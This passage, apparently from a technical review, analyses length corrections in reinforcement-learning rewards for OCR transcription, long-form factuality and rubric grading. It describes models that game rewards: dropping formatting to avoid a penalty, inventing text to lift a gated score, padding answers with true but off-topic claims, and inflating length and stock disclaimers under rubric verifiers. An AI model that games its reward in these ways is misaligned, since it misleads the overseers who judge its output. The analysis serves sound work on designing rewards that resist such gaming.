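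The repetition factor applies at any length. If a model transcribes the whole 3,000-character page and then repeats one line for another 1,500 characters, the length is still within the dead band, but a third of the output is repetition, so the gate falls to 0.67.

The gate and the length penalty cover different cases. A rollout that got nothing right has no credit for the gate to reduce, so only the length penalty, which is subtracted, can lower its reward for running on. In this example, the length penalty reaches its maximum at 6,900 characters, while the gate keeps falling until about 12,670. Beyond that, neither lowers the reward any further, although other components still reward a clean ending and penalise repetition.

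The short factor can reward invented text, a side effect that Rangapur and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a model can read only the first 600 characters of the page. If it stops there, its edit similarity of 0.20 shrinks to 0.09. If it adds 950 characters of invented text, the similarity is still 0.20, because wrong characters lower it no more than missing ones do, but the gate rises to 1. The invented text more than doubles the credit, much as filler can raise the BLEU score of a short translation. None of the 12 penalties checks specifically for invented text of ordinary length. Reading the missing text correctly would earn far more credit, so the incentive matters mainly on pages that the model can't read.

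### Why short outputs lose credit but nothing is subtracted

Rangapur and colleagues subtract nothing for short outputs because a penalty could give an empty output a higher reward than half a page. They don't give an example. A penalty that grows with the amount of missing text can't do this by itself, because an empty page would lose at least as much as half a page and earn less for content. The empty page could score higher only if the deduction didn't apply to it.

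A programmer could easily allow this by accident. Suppose the content score is the share of the page transcribed correctly, and the penalty is 1.2 times the share missing. Suppose also that the program skips the penalty when the output is empty, because there is nothing to measure. The rewards are then

whole page = 1

half a page = 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.5 = −0.1

empty page = 0

Under this reward, any output that transcribes less than about 55% of the page scores below an empty output. If a group has three outputs that each transcribe half the page and one that is empty, GRPO gives the empty output an advantage of +1.73 and trains the model to write nothing.

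OCRia-1's reward multiplies content credit by a length factor, which reduces the credit for a short output without removing it. Half of a 3,000-character page keeps 0.97 of its credit. The factor never falls below 0.3, so very short outputs can still score higher than empty ones. If it could fall to zero, a model that transcribed only the heading would get no more content credit than one that wrote nothing, and the gated scores would not encourage it to start transcribing.

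### When leaving out a table costs less than cutting it short

Long tables create the same problem. An HTML table needs a closing tag, and a missing one is easy to detect, so developers might penalise any output with an unclosed table. But an output that omits the table avoids this penalty. Suppose a page has a 40-row table worth up to 0.5, in proportion to the rows transcribed, and the penalty for an unclosed table is 0.4.

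| Output | Penalty for unclosed tables only | Penalty for unclosed tables or too few rows |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 rows | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 rows, then stops | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| No table | 0 | −0.40 |

With the simpler penalty, a model that can't finish the table should start it only if it can write more than 32 rows. If it usually runs out of space on long tables, it would learn to skip them. Rangapur and colleagues therefore apply the penalty when the reference has a table and the output either leaves a table unclosed or has far fewer rows than the reference. An output with no table has no rows, so it is now penalised too.

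A further penalty applies on pages with a table or chart if the output lacks an HTML table with at least one real cell. This also discourages omission, but a table with one real cell would avoid it, so the reward still needs the check on rows.

Tables can also end early for reasons unrelated to the reward. On a test page with a table of 195 rows and 18 columns, OCRia-1 wrote 183 rows in order, reached its limit of 24,576 tokens and stopped without the closing tags. In tests of the 4-billion-parameter model, output ended abnormally on 6 of 13 pages with more than 1,000 cells but only 1 of 490 pages with fewer. The references for the largest tables had a median length of 24,139 tokens, so many of them barely fitted within the limit or exceeded it.

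### Testing the reward on constructed answers

Rangapur and colleagues test every reward term on constructed answers before training. This can expose a flaw before a model has the chance to exploit it. They drew three rules from the tests:

- **Return zero when there is nothing to compare.** Some components had returned a fixed middle score in that case, so an empty answer earned a quarter of the total. This would happen, for example, if components with half of the total weight each returned 0.5.
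- **Give credit for order only if there is content.** An output with no text has nothing out of order, so a check on order alone would reward it.
- **Give credit for counts or labels only if the elements are in the right places.** Without this rule, an output with the right number of elements could earn a high score even if it misplaced every one.

The rule about returning zero is safe for a score, where zero means no credit, but not for a penalty, where zero means no deduction. This is why the empty page in the constructed example received no penalty. An empty answer therefore needs testing against the whole reward as well as each component.

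These tests can find only the tricks developers think to construct. They also don't measure how strongly each component will influence training, which caused the next failure.

### A model that dropped formatting to avoid a penalty

Within ten steps of one of Rangapur and colleagues' runs, formatting became the largest influence on how rollouts ranked. Tables' influence fell by half, and table scores got worse. A published remedy is to standardise each component within its group before adding them up, so that every component has the same spread.

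Standardising the table score and the penalty separately works badly when the penalty is usually zero. Suppose four rollouts have table scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the last gets a penalty of 0.04 for slightly too much bold text. Subtracting the penalty leaves it with 0.86, still the highest score. Standardising turns its table score into +1.26 and its penalty into −1.73, for a total of −0.47. It now ranks third, and the update makes its transcription less likely because of a few extra bold words.

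This method's penalty was meant to stop excess formatting, but the surest way to avoid it was to use no formatting at all. In one run, the model removed formatting for this reason, and its formatting score collapsed. Unlike in successful reward hacking, the developers' overall score also fell, so the problem was easy to see.

Rangapur and colleagues' revised method leaves such penalties out of the standardisation, but they tested it only on stored rollouts. OCRia-1 instead uses weights set by hand, but it can automatically cut the weight of a panel (a group of related components) by up to 70% when rollouts stop differing on it. This could weaken a length penalty while it is working, since a penalty that no rollout incurs doesn't vary. Developers can exempt a panel from the adjustment. The gate is less exposed to this problem because it is part of the content scores, so it stays in proportion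 to them whatever their weight.

### No experiment isolates the gate

Rangapur and colleagues tested image resolution, the choice of training pages and the balance between components, but did not compare training with and without the gate. They set the gate separately for each run and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final model, so the printed thresholds may not apply to every run that contributed to it. They attribute the model's performance mainly to its training data.

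Comparisons with other models don't show what the gate contributed, because the models differ in size, data and reward. OCRia-1 averaged 0.87 on ParseBench, a benchmark of business documents, against 0.74 for Infinity-Parser2-Pro, whose published description mentions no penalties for degenerate output. On olmOCR-bench, OCRia-1 scored 83.5 and Infinity-Parser2-Pro 83.2 in Rangapur and colleagues' own runs, but Infinity-Parser2-Pro's developers report 87.6. The case for the gate rests on the arithmetic and the constructed answers. The run that lost its formatting shows that such incentives can change what the model writes, but it involved a different component.

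### Rewards made of pass-or-fail tests

Other developers have tried to avoid the weaknesses of edit distance by changing what they score. In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) trained a transcription model on pass-or-fail tests. A test may check that a phrase appears, that a page number does not, that two sentences are in the right order or that one table cell is next to another. Each page gets partial credit equal to the share of tests passed, so an output that passes 4 of 6 gets a reward of 0.67.

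They object that edit distance counts some differences that don't matter and undervalues some that do. A caption beside two paragraphs can correctly come before or after them in the transcription, but edit distance gives a better score to whichever position the reference uses. It may even give a better score to an output that interrupts the text by inserting the caption between the paragraphs. Rangapur and colleagues object in turn that a pass-or-fail test gives a nearly correct table the same score as a missing one. This is true of any single test, but several tests on different cells can still give the two different scores.

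When a transcription is scored by tests, text that no test covers doesn't affect the score. Poznanski and colleagues made 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, or about 14 per page, so a model could omit or add a good deal of text without failing one. Omitting text is riskier than adding it, because the model has no access to the tests and any passage it omits might be covered by one. Most added text would fail only a test for unwanted phrases, long repetitions or characters from the wrong language.

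Poznanski and colleagues also gave a separate reward to any output that ended with the end-of-sequence token. In captioning, scoring this token penalised captions that ended in the wrong place. Here an output gets the full reward wherever it ends, even after one line, so the reward discourages endless output but not truncation.

Their model also had a safeguard outside training. A low temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable words more often, gave better transcriptions but more endless loops. The system therefore started at 0.1 and retried at a higher temperature, up to 0.8, whenever an output failed to end. This raised the first version's benchmark score from 68.2 to 72.8. The loops occurred before any reinforcement learning, so the reward can't have caused them.

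Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, used the same kind of tests but rewarded the model for including headers, footers and page numbers, because they wanted complete transcriptions. The original tests for this text reward leaving it out, and Taghadouini and colleagues point out that even an empty output can get a perfect score on them. After training, the model's score on those original tests fell from 31.1 to 19.7, so it was probably including more of this text.

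They also penalised repetition, measured by how much a file-compression program could shrink the output, since repeated text compresses to almost nothing. The share of outputs with loops fell from 1.14% before reinforcement learning to 0.50% after. The penalty probably helped, but the training also rewarded proper endings and correct content, and there was no run without the penalty. The count of loops also used compression, so it would miss the same kinds of repetition as the penalty, such as a line with a number that changes each time. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) also has a component that detects overlong and repetitive outputs.

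For a version of the model that also locates pictures on the page, Taghadouini and colleagues used length damping in both directions. Each picture has a numbered label and a box around it. The reward is the average overlap between predicted and correct boxes for the labels that match, multiplied by

number of matching labels / larger of the predicted and correct numbers

If a page has four pictures, a model that finds two perfectly gets 0.5. A model that finds all four and invents four more also gets 0.5. Without the damping factor, both would get full marks, because the average covers only matching labels. The formula is the same as GLEU's, with pictures in place of runs of words. It has no dead band because the number of pictures is usually clear.

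### Counting paragraphs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, limited length by counting paragraphs. Their reward adds three terms:

- edit similarity
- 1 − |output paragraphs − reference paragraphs| / reference paragraphs
- 1 − pairs of paragraphs in the wrong order / largest possible number of such pairs

The paper defines edit similarity over the whole output, but it also describes matching each output paragraph with one in the reference and averaging the similarity over the matched pairs. The choice of definition matters for truncation, so the table gives the total reward under each one for a page of ten equally long paragraphs in the correct order.

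| Output | Similarity over the whole page | Similarity averaged over matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten correct paragraphs | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First five correct, then stops | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| First five correct, next five only 20% similar | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Ten correct, then ten invented | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Averaging similarity over matched pairs ignores missing paragraphs, so on its own it would reward stopping before the difficult part of the page. Adding the paragraph count offsets this, so that finishing the page badly scores slightly higher than stopping halfway. The count also penalises invented paragraphs, but extra text within a paragraph affects only the similarity.

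The last row breaks Rangapur and colleagues' rule about order because the formula, taken literally, gives an empty output a third of the maximum reward for having no paragraphs in the wrong order. An empty output still wouldn't be the best choice, since any correct paragraph raises the total.

Unlike Rangapur and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained versions of their model with different parts of the reward. The scores below are edit distances, so lower is better. The last column is an average over nine document types.

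| Training | English pages | Chinese pages | Document types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 | 0.183 |
| Edit similarity only | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
| With paragraph count | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| With paragraph count and order | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.104 |

Adding the paragraph count reduced the average error across document types by more than a quarter. This is better evidence for a length-related term than OCRia-1 provides, because the runs used the same starting model and the same 43,000 pages. But it doesn't show that the term prevented truncation or padding. The count also trains the model to divide paragraphs in the right places, which could lower the error without changing how much it writes. Comparing output length with reference length in each run would separate the two effects.

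## Long answers: claim precision favours brevity and checklists favour length

A page has one correct transcription, but a request for a biography or for medical advice has many good answers of different lengths. Developers mostly score such answers in one of two ways. They split the answer into separate claims and measure the share that are true, which is a form of precision and rewards short answers, or they write a checklist of points that a good answer should include and measure the share it covers, which is a form of recall and rewards long answers.

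### Scoring the share of claims that are true

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each give one piece of information. They check every fact against a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the answer

FActScore splits sentences into individual facts because a single sentence often mixes true and false information, as about 40% of ChatGPT's did. In the main study, people checked model-written biographies of 183 individuals. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts and scored 58.3% for factual precision.

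The score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so an answer with 3 true facts out of 3 gets 100%, while one with 40 out of 50 gets 80%. Refusing to answer doesn't lower the score either, because the average covers only the questions the model answered. Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems. One of their examples is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen.

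Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of an answer in all three systems they studied, so stopping early would usually raise the score. They suggest that models give the best-known facts first and that early errors lead to later ones.

The results on PyPI's *FActScore* page show this effect. Alpaca 65B scores 55.6% and Vicuna 13B scores 46.6%, but Alpaca's biographies average 17 facts and Vicuna's 51. That is roughly 10 true and 8 false facts for Alpaca, and 24 true and 27 false for Vicuna. Which is better depends on how much harm a false fact does compared with a missing one. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

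The developers later added a penalty for very short answers. A release note on Safety CLI, a site that tracks software packages, compares it with BLEU's brevity penalty. By default it applies to answers with fewer than γ = 10 facts, or about two sentences. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) prints the formula as exp((1 − γ)/n), where n is the number of facts, but this is probably a misprint. It would leave a nine-fact answer with 37% of its score and an eleven-fact answer with all of it. BLEU's form has no such jump:

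penalty = exp(1 − γ/n) if n < γ

With this version, three true facts score 0.10, five score 0.37 and nine score 0.89. Ten safe facts still get full marks and beat the answer with 40 true facts out of 50, because the score is plain precision again once an answer reaches ten facts.

### F1@K and the choice of K

Wei and colleagues (2024) added a measure of recall. Nobody can list every fact that an ideal long answer should include, so they chose a number, K, to stand in for the size of the missing reference. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts up to which a user cares about recall. If an answer makes C claims and S of them are supported, its precision is S/C and

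recall = S / K, capped at 1

F1@K combines the two in the same way as ordinary F1.

With K at 64, an answer with 3 of 3 claims supported has a recall of 0.05 and scores 0.09. An answer with 40 of 50 claims supported has a recall of 0.63 and scores 0.70, so it ranks above the first, whereas FActScore ranks it below.

Until an answer has K supported claims, F1@K equals 2S/(C + K), which is ordinary F1 with an imaginary reference of K items. The F1 rule for guessing therefore applies, and the answer with 40 of 50 claims supported would gain from any further claim with more than a 35% chance of being true. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, so only precision matters. If K were 32, the same answer would gain only from a further claim with more than an 80% chance of being true.

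K therefore determines which answer length scores highest. Suppose a model's first 10 claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the next 20 an 80% chance, the next 40 a 50% chance and the next 80 a 20% chance. The table gives F1@K for four answers, assuming that each contains exactly the expected number of true claims.

| Claims made | True claims | Precision | K = 10 | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 200 |
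|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 70 | 45.5 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 61.5 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

At each value of K, a different answer from the same model scores highest. At K = 200, most claims in the highest-scoring of the four answers are false.

*VERISCORE* (2024) sets K for each subject area to the median number of claims in all the compared models' answers. This ties K to what models write rather than to what readers need. The median also includes false claims, so K is higher in areas where models invent a lot. If the other models' answers grew until K rose from 64 to 100, the score of an unchanged answer with 40 of 50 claims supported would drop from 0.70 to 0.53.

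K is not arbitrary when the task fixes the content. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* gives the model a list of claims to include in a text and sets K to the number of claims on the list.

### Training on claim precision

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used such scores to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. They object to K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and instead report precision alongside the number of supported claims. They sped up *VERISCORE*'s method of checking claims through web searches from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, so that it could run during reinforcement learning.

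Chen and colleagues report that a model trained only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because producing one correct fact is far easier than producing 50 without an error. Their clearest published figures come from a preliminary stage that used no reward. They sampled ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, so selecting precise answers may not explain the whole drop in supported claims.

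They then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, using only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by no more than about 10%, because the model could otherwise have learned that shorter answers are better. Nakov and colleagues had used a similar cut-off to keep PRO, the translation-tuning method, from learning from extreme lengths. The resulting model produced 25.7 supported claims per answer with a precision of 67.8%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

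For GRPO, Chen and colleagues combined three terms. With F supported claims out of T,

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preference

where preference is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithm rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues put the +1 in the first term to avoid dividing by zero, but it also works as a mild penalty on brevity. A perfect answer scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.75 with three and 0.98 with fifty, so 9 correct claims out of 10, at 0.82, beat 3 out of 3.

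The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
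| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

When precision was the only reward, supported claims rose by more than a quarter and total claims fell only from about 46 to 40, so answers did not become less detailed. The +1 in the formula favours detail, but its effect is very small at 40 claims. This comparison therefore doesn't reproduce the extreme shortening that Chen and colleagues describe, although the formula clearly creates an incentive for it.

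The answers became less relevant instead. The model with the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it had added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

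Claim precision can't detect over-generation when the extra claims are true but off-topic. If the reference is a list, an off-topic item matches nothing on it and lowers precision, but without a reference, a claim counts as correct if it is true, even if it is irrelevant to the question. In Min and colleagues' study, the people checking biographies could mark a fact as irrelevant, which counted against the score, but automatic checkers usually check only whether a source supports the claim.

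The preference term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so its reward gives no weight to detail. For an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, a new claim raises the precision term if it has more than a 73% chance of being true. Raising the detail weight to 0.1 lowers this threshold only to 65%, but it increased the number of supported claims by half and pushed the win rate below 50% again.

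Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation, so these results depend on automatic judges. A high win rate is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the same study, GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ, a reasoning model, to those of a comparable model in 68% of cases, even though QwQ's precision was 38.3% and the other model's was 51.4%. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims, so the judge may have favoured detail. The preference term is a useful check on relevance only because the precision term limits false claims.

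### Checklists reward whatever they list

A checklist solves the problem of the missing reference by naming the points an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a list of facts for each question before training, and adds a penalty for excessive length to its reward. More general checklists, called rubrics, also cover matters such as tone or safety warnings. A language model, the verifier, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and in the simplest case

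rubric reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The length of the answer does not appear in this formula. Extra text can lower the reward only if it breaks a criterion.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such a reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject they ran the training twice, once with GPT-4o mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The results were judged by a panel of three more capable models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

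The panel compared answers from before and after training with the strong verifier on medical questions. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they rated overall quality without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. These are the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
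|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over the same training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' contents may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts with about 26 criteria each, 90.2% of the weight was for things that should be present, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was for things that should be absent, such as errors or invented details. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6%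 to 60.4%, and a model can earn that credit by adding the same few sentences to every answer.

The model never saw the rubric while answering, which probably favoured longer answers. In a separate test, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the instructions of the untrained medical model, and its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The untrained model could therefore supply many of the required points when the rubric listed them. A model that has to guess the required points can raise its score by including more material.

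### How strong the link with length is

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44). For absence criteria, both correlations were close to zero.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and it is weaker than it looks. Comparing each question only with itself controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for the effect of training time. Length and presence scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. A direct test would be to train the same model with more weight on absence criteria, or with an added length penalty, and compare the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this reweighting, and adding negative criteria, as future work.

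The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect the length of the answers. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The instructions told judges to rate answers by their number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two errors and a 1 for five or more, so an answer that doubles in length at a constant error rate can get a lower rating. They also told judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it makes the judges' lower ratings for longer answers less surprising, and no human readers confirmed those ratings.

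The pattern was milder on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight. That may explain why judges with and without the rubric agreed more often, but not why answers were shorter on HealthBench, because the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases and only the test questions differed.

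### Separating length from weak checking

Some other failures in the study happen because the verifier gives credit for points the answer doesn't make. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by counting the criteria that the verifier marked as newly met since the previous checkpoint but all three panel members rejected.

| Training run | New credits the panel rejected | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating |
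|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 39% rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong verifier | 15–21% | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak verifier | 63% rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28% | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The false credits fall into three groups of similar size. The verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. None of these errors requires a long answer. They became more common only with the weak verifier, and the same rise appeared when the trained model had 14 or 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with the stronger verifier finished at 0.316. A better verifier is the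 remedy for this part of the problem.

Even with the strong verifier, however, answers grew longer and their overall ratings fell in both subjects. This is the part of the decline that length and rubric design could explain, because most of the credit was now genuine.

Weak checking probably also makes answers longer. In both subjects, answers grew more under the weak verifier, as expected if loosely related paragraphs can earn credit. But length alone does not explain the ratings. The science model with the weak verifier lengthened its answers less than the medical model with the strong verifier, yet its rating fell further.

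### Changing what the checklist charges for

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies from step to step. It targets models that learn the habits of a particular judge. In principle it does little about padding, because a random subset of equally weighted criteria gives the same score on average as the full rubric. Its main test compares the training judge with a stronger one, and both would credit a long answer that makes the required points. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training, which could help with length if the repairs add criteria for what an answer should leave out.

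A rubric can include a criterion against verbosity, and Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions to their verifiers give "Is overly verbose" as an example of an undesirable property. But among 26 equally weighted criteria, one such criterion would be worth less than 4% of the reward. A model that met two more criteria by writing twice as much would still earn a higher reward. HealthBench's own score subtracts points for undesirable content and divides the result by the total of the positive points, so an answer's length affects it only through the criteria.

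*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a benchmark for factual completeness, discourages guessing by penalising contradictions. A required point earns 1 if the answer makes it, partial credit if the answer is roughly right, 0 if it is missing and a negative score if the answer contradicts it. If a contradiction lost half a point, for example, a guess that would be either right or contradictory would need more than a one-in-three chance of being right to raise the score. The contradiction also increases the denominator, which raises that threshold further. Essential points and background have separate fixed weights, so a long series of minor details cannot outweigh a missing essential point. These rules reduce the benefit of false and trivial additions that concern points on the checklist, but they do not penalise length directly, so true statements that no criterion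 mentions do not lower the score.

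## The length corrections compared on the same outputs

Developers used each length correction on a different task, so their results don't show how the formulas rank. The table compares the formulas on the same outputs, showing the factor by which each would multiply the scores of outputs from 10 to 80 words long when the reference has 20 words. The fixed Gaussian comes from CIDEr-D, with σ set to 6 words. The relative Gaussian is CIDEr-R's exp(−d²/L²), where d is the difference in length in words and L is the reference's length. The gate comes from OCRia-1, but omits the 250-character allowance and the repetition factor.

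| Correction | 10 words | 18 words | 20 words | 30 words | 80 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity penalty (BLEU) | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Relative Gaussian | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.0001 |
| Relative Gaussian with CIDEr-R's 0.2 exponent | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Reciprocal of the excess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Ratio of counts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
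| Ratio of logarithms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gate with a dead band | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the Gaussians and the gate penalise both outputs that are too short and outputs that are too long. The brevity penalty works only with a metric that already lowers the score for surplus words, and the three count-based factors work only with one that already lowers it for missing words. For example, a recall score with a brevity penalty still gives full marks to an 80-word output that contains the reference.

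For an output two words short, the brevity penalty lowers the score the most, and the gate and the count-based factors don't lower it. For an output 10 words short, the fixed Gaussian lowers it more than the brevity penalty does. Close to the reference's length, the brevity penalty takes off about 1% of the score for every 1% of the length that is missing. A Gaussian's reduction grows with the square of the difference in length, so small cuts barely lower the score.

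At 80 words the gate is exactly zero and the fixed Gaussian is practically zero. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which could in principle magnify even tiny differences, but programs usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding model, adds 10⁻⁶. The fixed Gaussian gives a 60-word output a factor of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a group of 60-word and 80-word outputs would have advantages of about 0.0001 at most, and the model would learn almost nothing about which outputs were less bad. The ratio of counts gives these outputs factors of 0.33 and 0.25, so it still distinguishes them.

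### Multiplying and subtracting

All the corrections in the table multiply the score. The alternative is to subtract a length penalty that doesn't depend on the score. Suppose one answer has five words, all wrong, with a recall of 0, and another has 60 words, including 10 of the reference's 20, with a recall of 0.50. Subtracting 0.01 per word gives −0.05 and −0.10, so the wrong answer scores higher. Multiplying by the ratio of counts instead gives 0 and 0.17, which ranks the partly right answer first.

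Multiplying the score by a length factor leaves an output with no content at zero. Subtracting a length penalty puts an output below an empty one if its score before the penalty is less than its length times the penalty per word.

This advantage of multiplying applies only to outputs that score zero. An output of only four correct words has a recall of 0.20 and no length penalty, so it beats the 60-word answer's 0.17. Multiplying also requires scores that are never negative. If a wrong answer scores −1, padding it to 80 words improves its reward to −0.25 under the ratio of counts, which would train the model to pad its mistakes. Long outputs that get nothing right still need a subtracted penalty, as in OCRia-1's reward.

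Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, make a general case for multiplying. Their method, GR3, uses no reference length. It compares each output with the others in its group:

reward = score / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

GRPO works from how far each reward departs from the group's average. If R is the score and S a length term that is higher for shorter outputs, that departure is

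adding λS: (R − mean R) + λ × (S − mean S)

multiplying by S: R × (S − mean S) + mean S × (R − mean R) − covariance of R and S

Adding the length term makes length count equally for right and wrong outputs. When the term is multiplied instead, the score weights it, so length makes no difference to an output that scores zero. The covariance is the same for the whole group and doesn't affect the ranking.

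GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem with adding worse. If every output in a group fails, R is the same for all of them, and the advantage becomes

advantage = (S − mean S) / standard deviation of S

The weight λ has cancelled out, so length alone determines the update for that group, however small the penalty, and the model learns to produce shorter failed outputs. This may explain why every value of λ that Li and colleagues tried led to rapid shortening and a worse task reward, while the multiplied version kept improving.

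### Experiments with GR3

Li and colleagues compared GR3 with ordinary GRPO on mathematics, programming and chat. Each cell shows the score, then the average length in tokens.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, 7B model) | 52.4; 13,213 | 57.1; 11,079 | 60.1; 7,923 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, 7B model) | 37.7; 11,496 | 42.4; 10,956 | 41.6; 7,504 |
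| Arena-Hard (chat, 8B model) | 77.2; 1,171 | 90.6; 2,343 | 92.8; 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, 4B model) | 40.1; 737 | 33.9; 1,993 | 44.1; 859 |

GR3 cut output length substantially in every row and lost at most 0.8 points. Ordinary GRPO lowered the 4B model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score but raised its Arena-Hard score, which isn't adjusted for length, from 66.6 to 85.8. Some of the Arena-Hard gain therefore probably came from longer outputs.

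Li and colleagues also tested an existing method that penalizes only correct answers, in proportion to how unusual their length is within the group. On MATH500, a set of easier problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 76.0 or 60.5, depending on the penalty's strength, against 87.2 for GRPO and 88.7 for GR3. The method divides each difference in length by the standard deviation of the group's lengths. Answers to easy problems have nearly the same length, so a few extra tokens count as extreme, and the model learned to leave out necessary steps.

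These results support multiplying over subtracting, but they are weaker evidence about partial credit against a reference, because the mathematics and programming scores were all-or-nothing and the chat scores came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. GR3 also relies on the score alone to discourage truncation. With α at 0.33, the value used for mathematics, an output half the group's average length needs only 88% of an average-length output's score to match its reward. That is safe for transcription, where half the length usually means half the score, but it would encourage the model to stop early under a metric that gives most of its credit for the opening lines.

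### Length terms for successful outputs only

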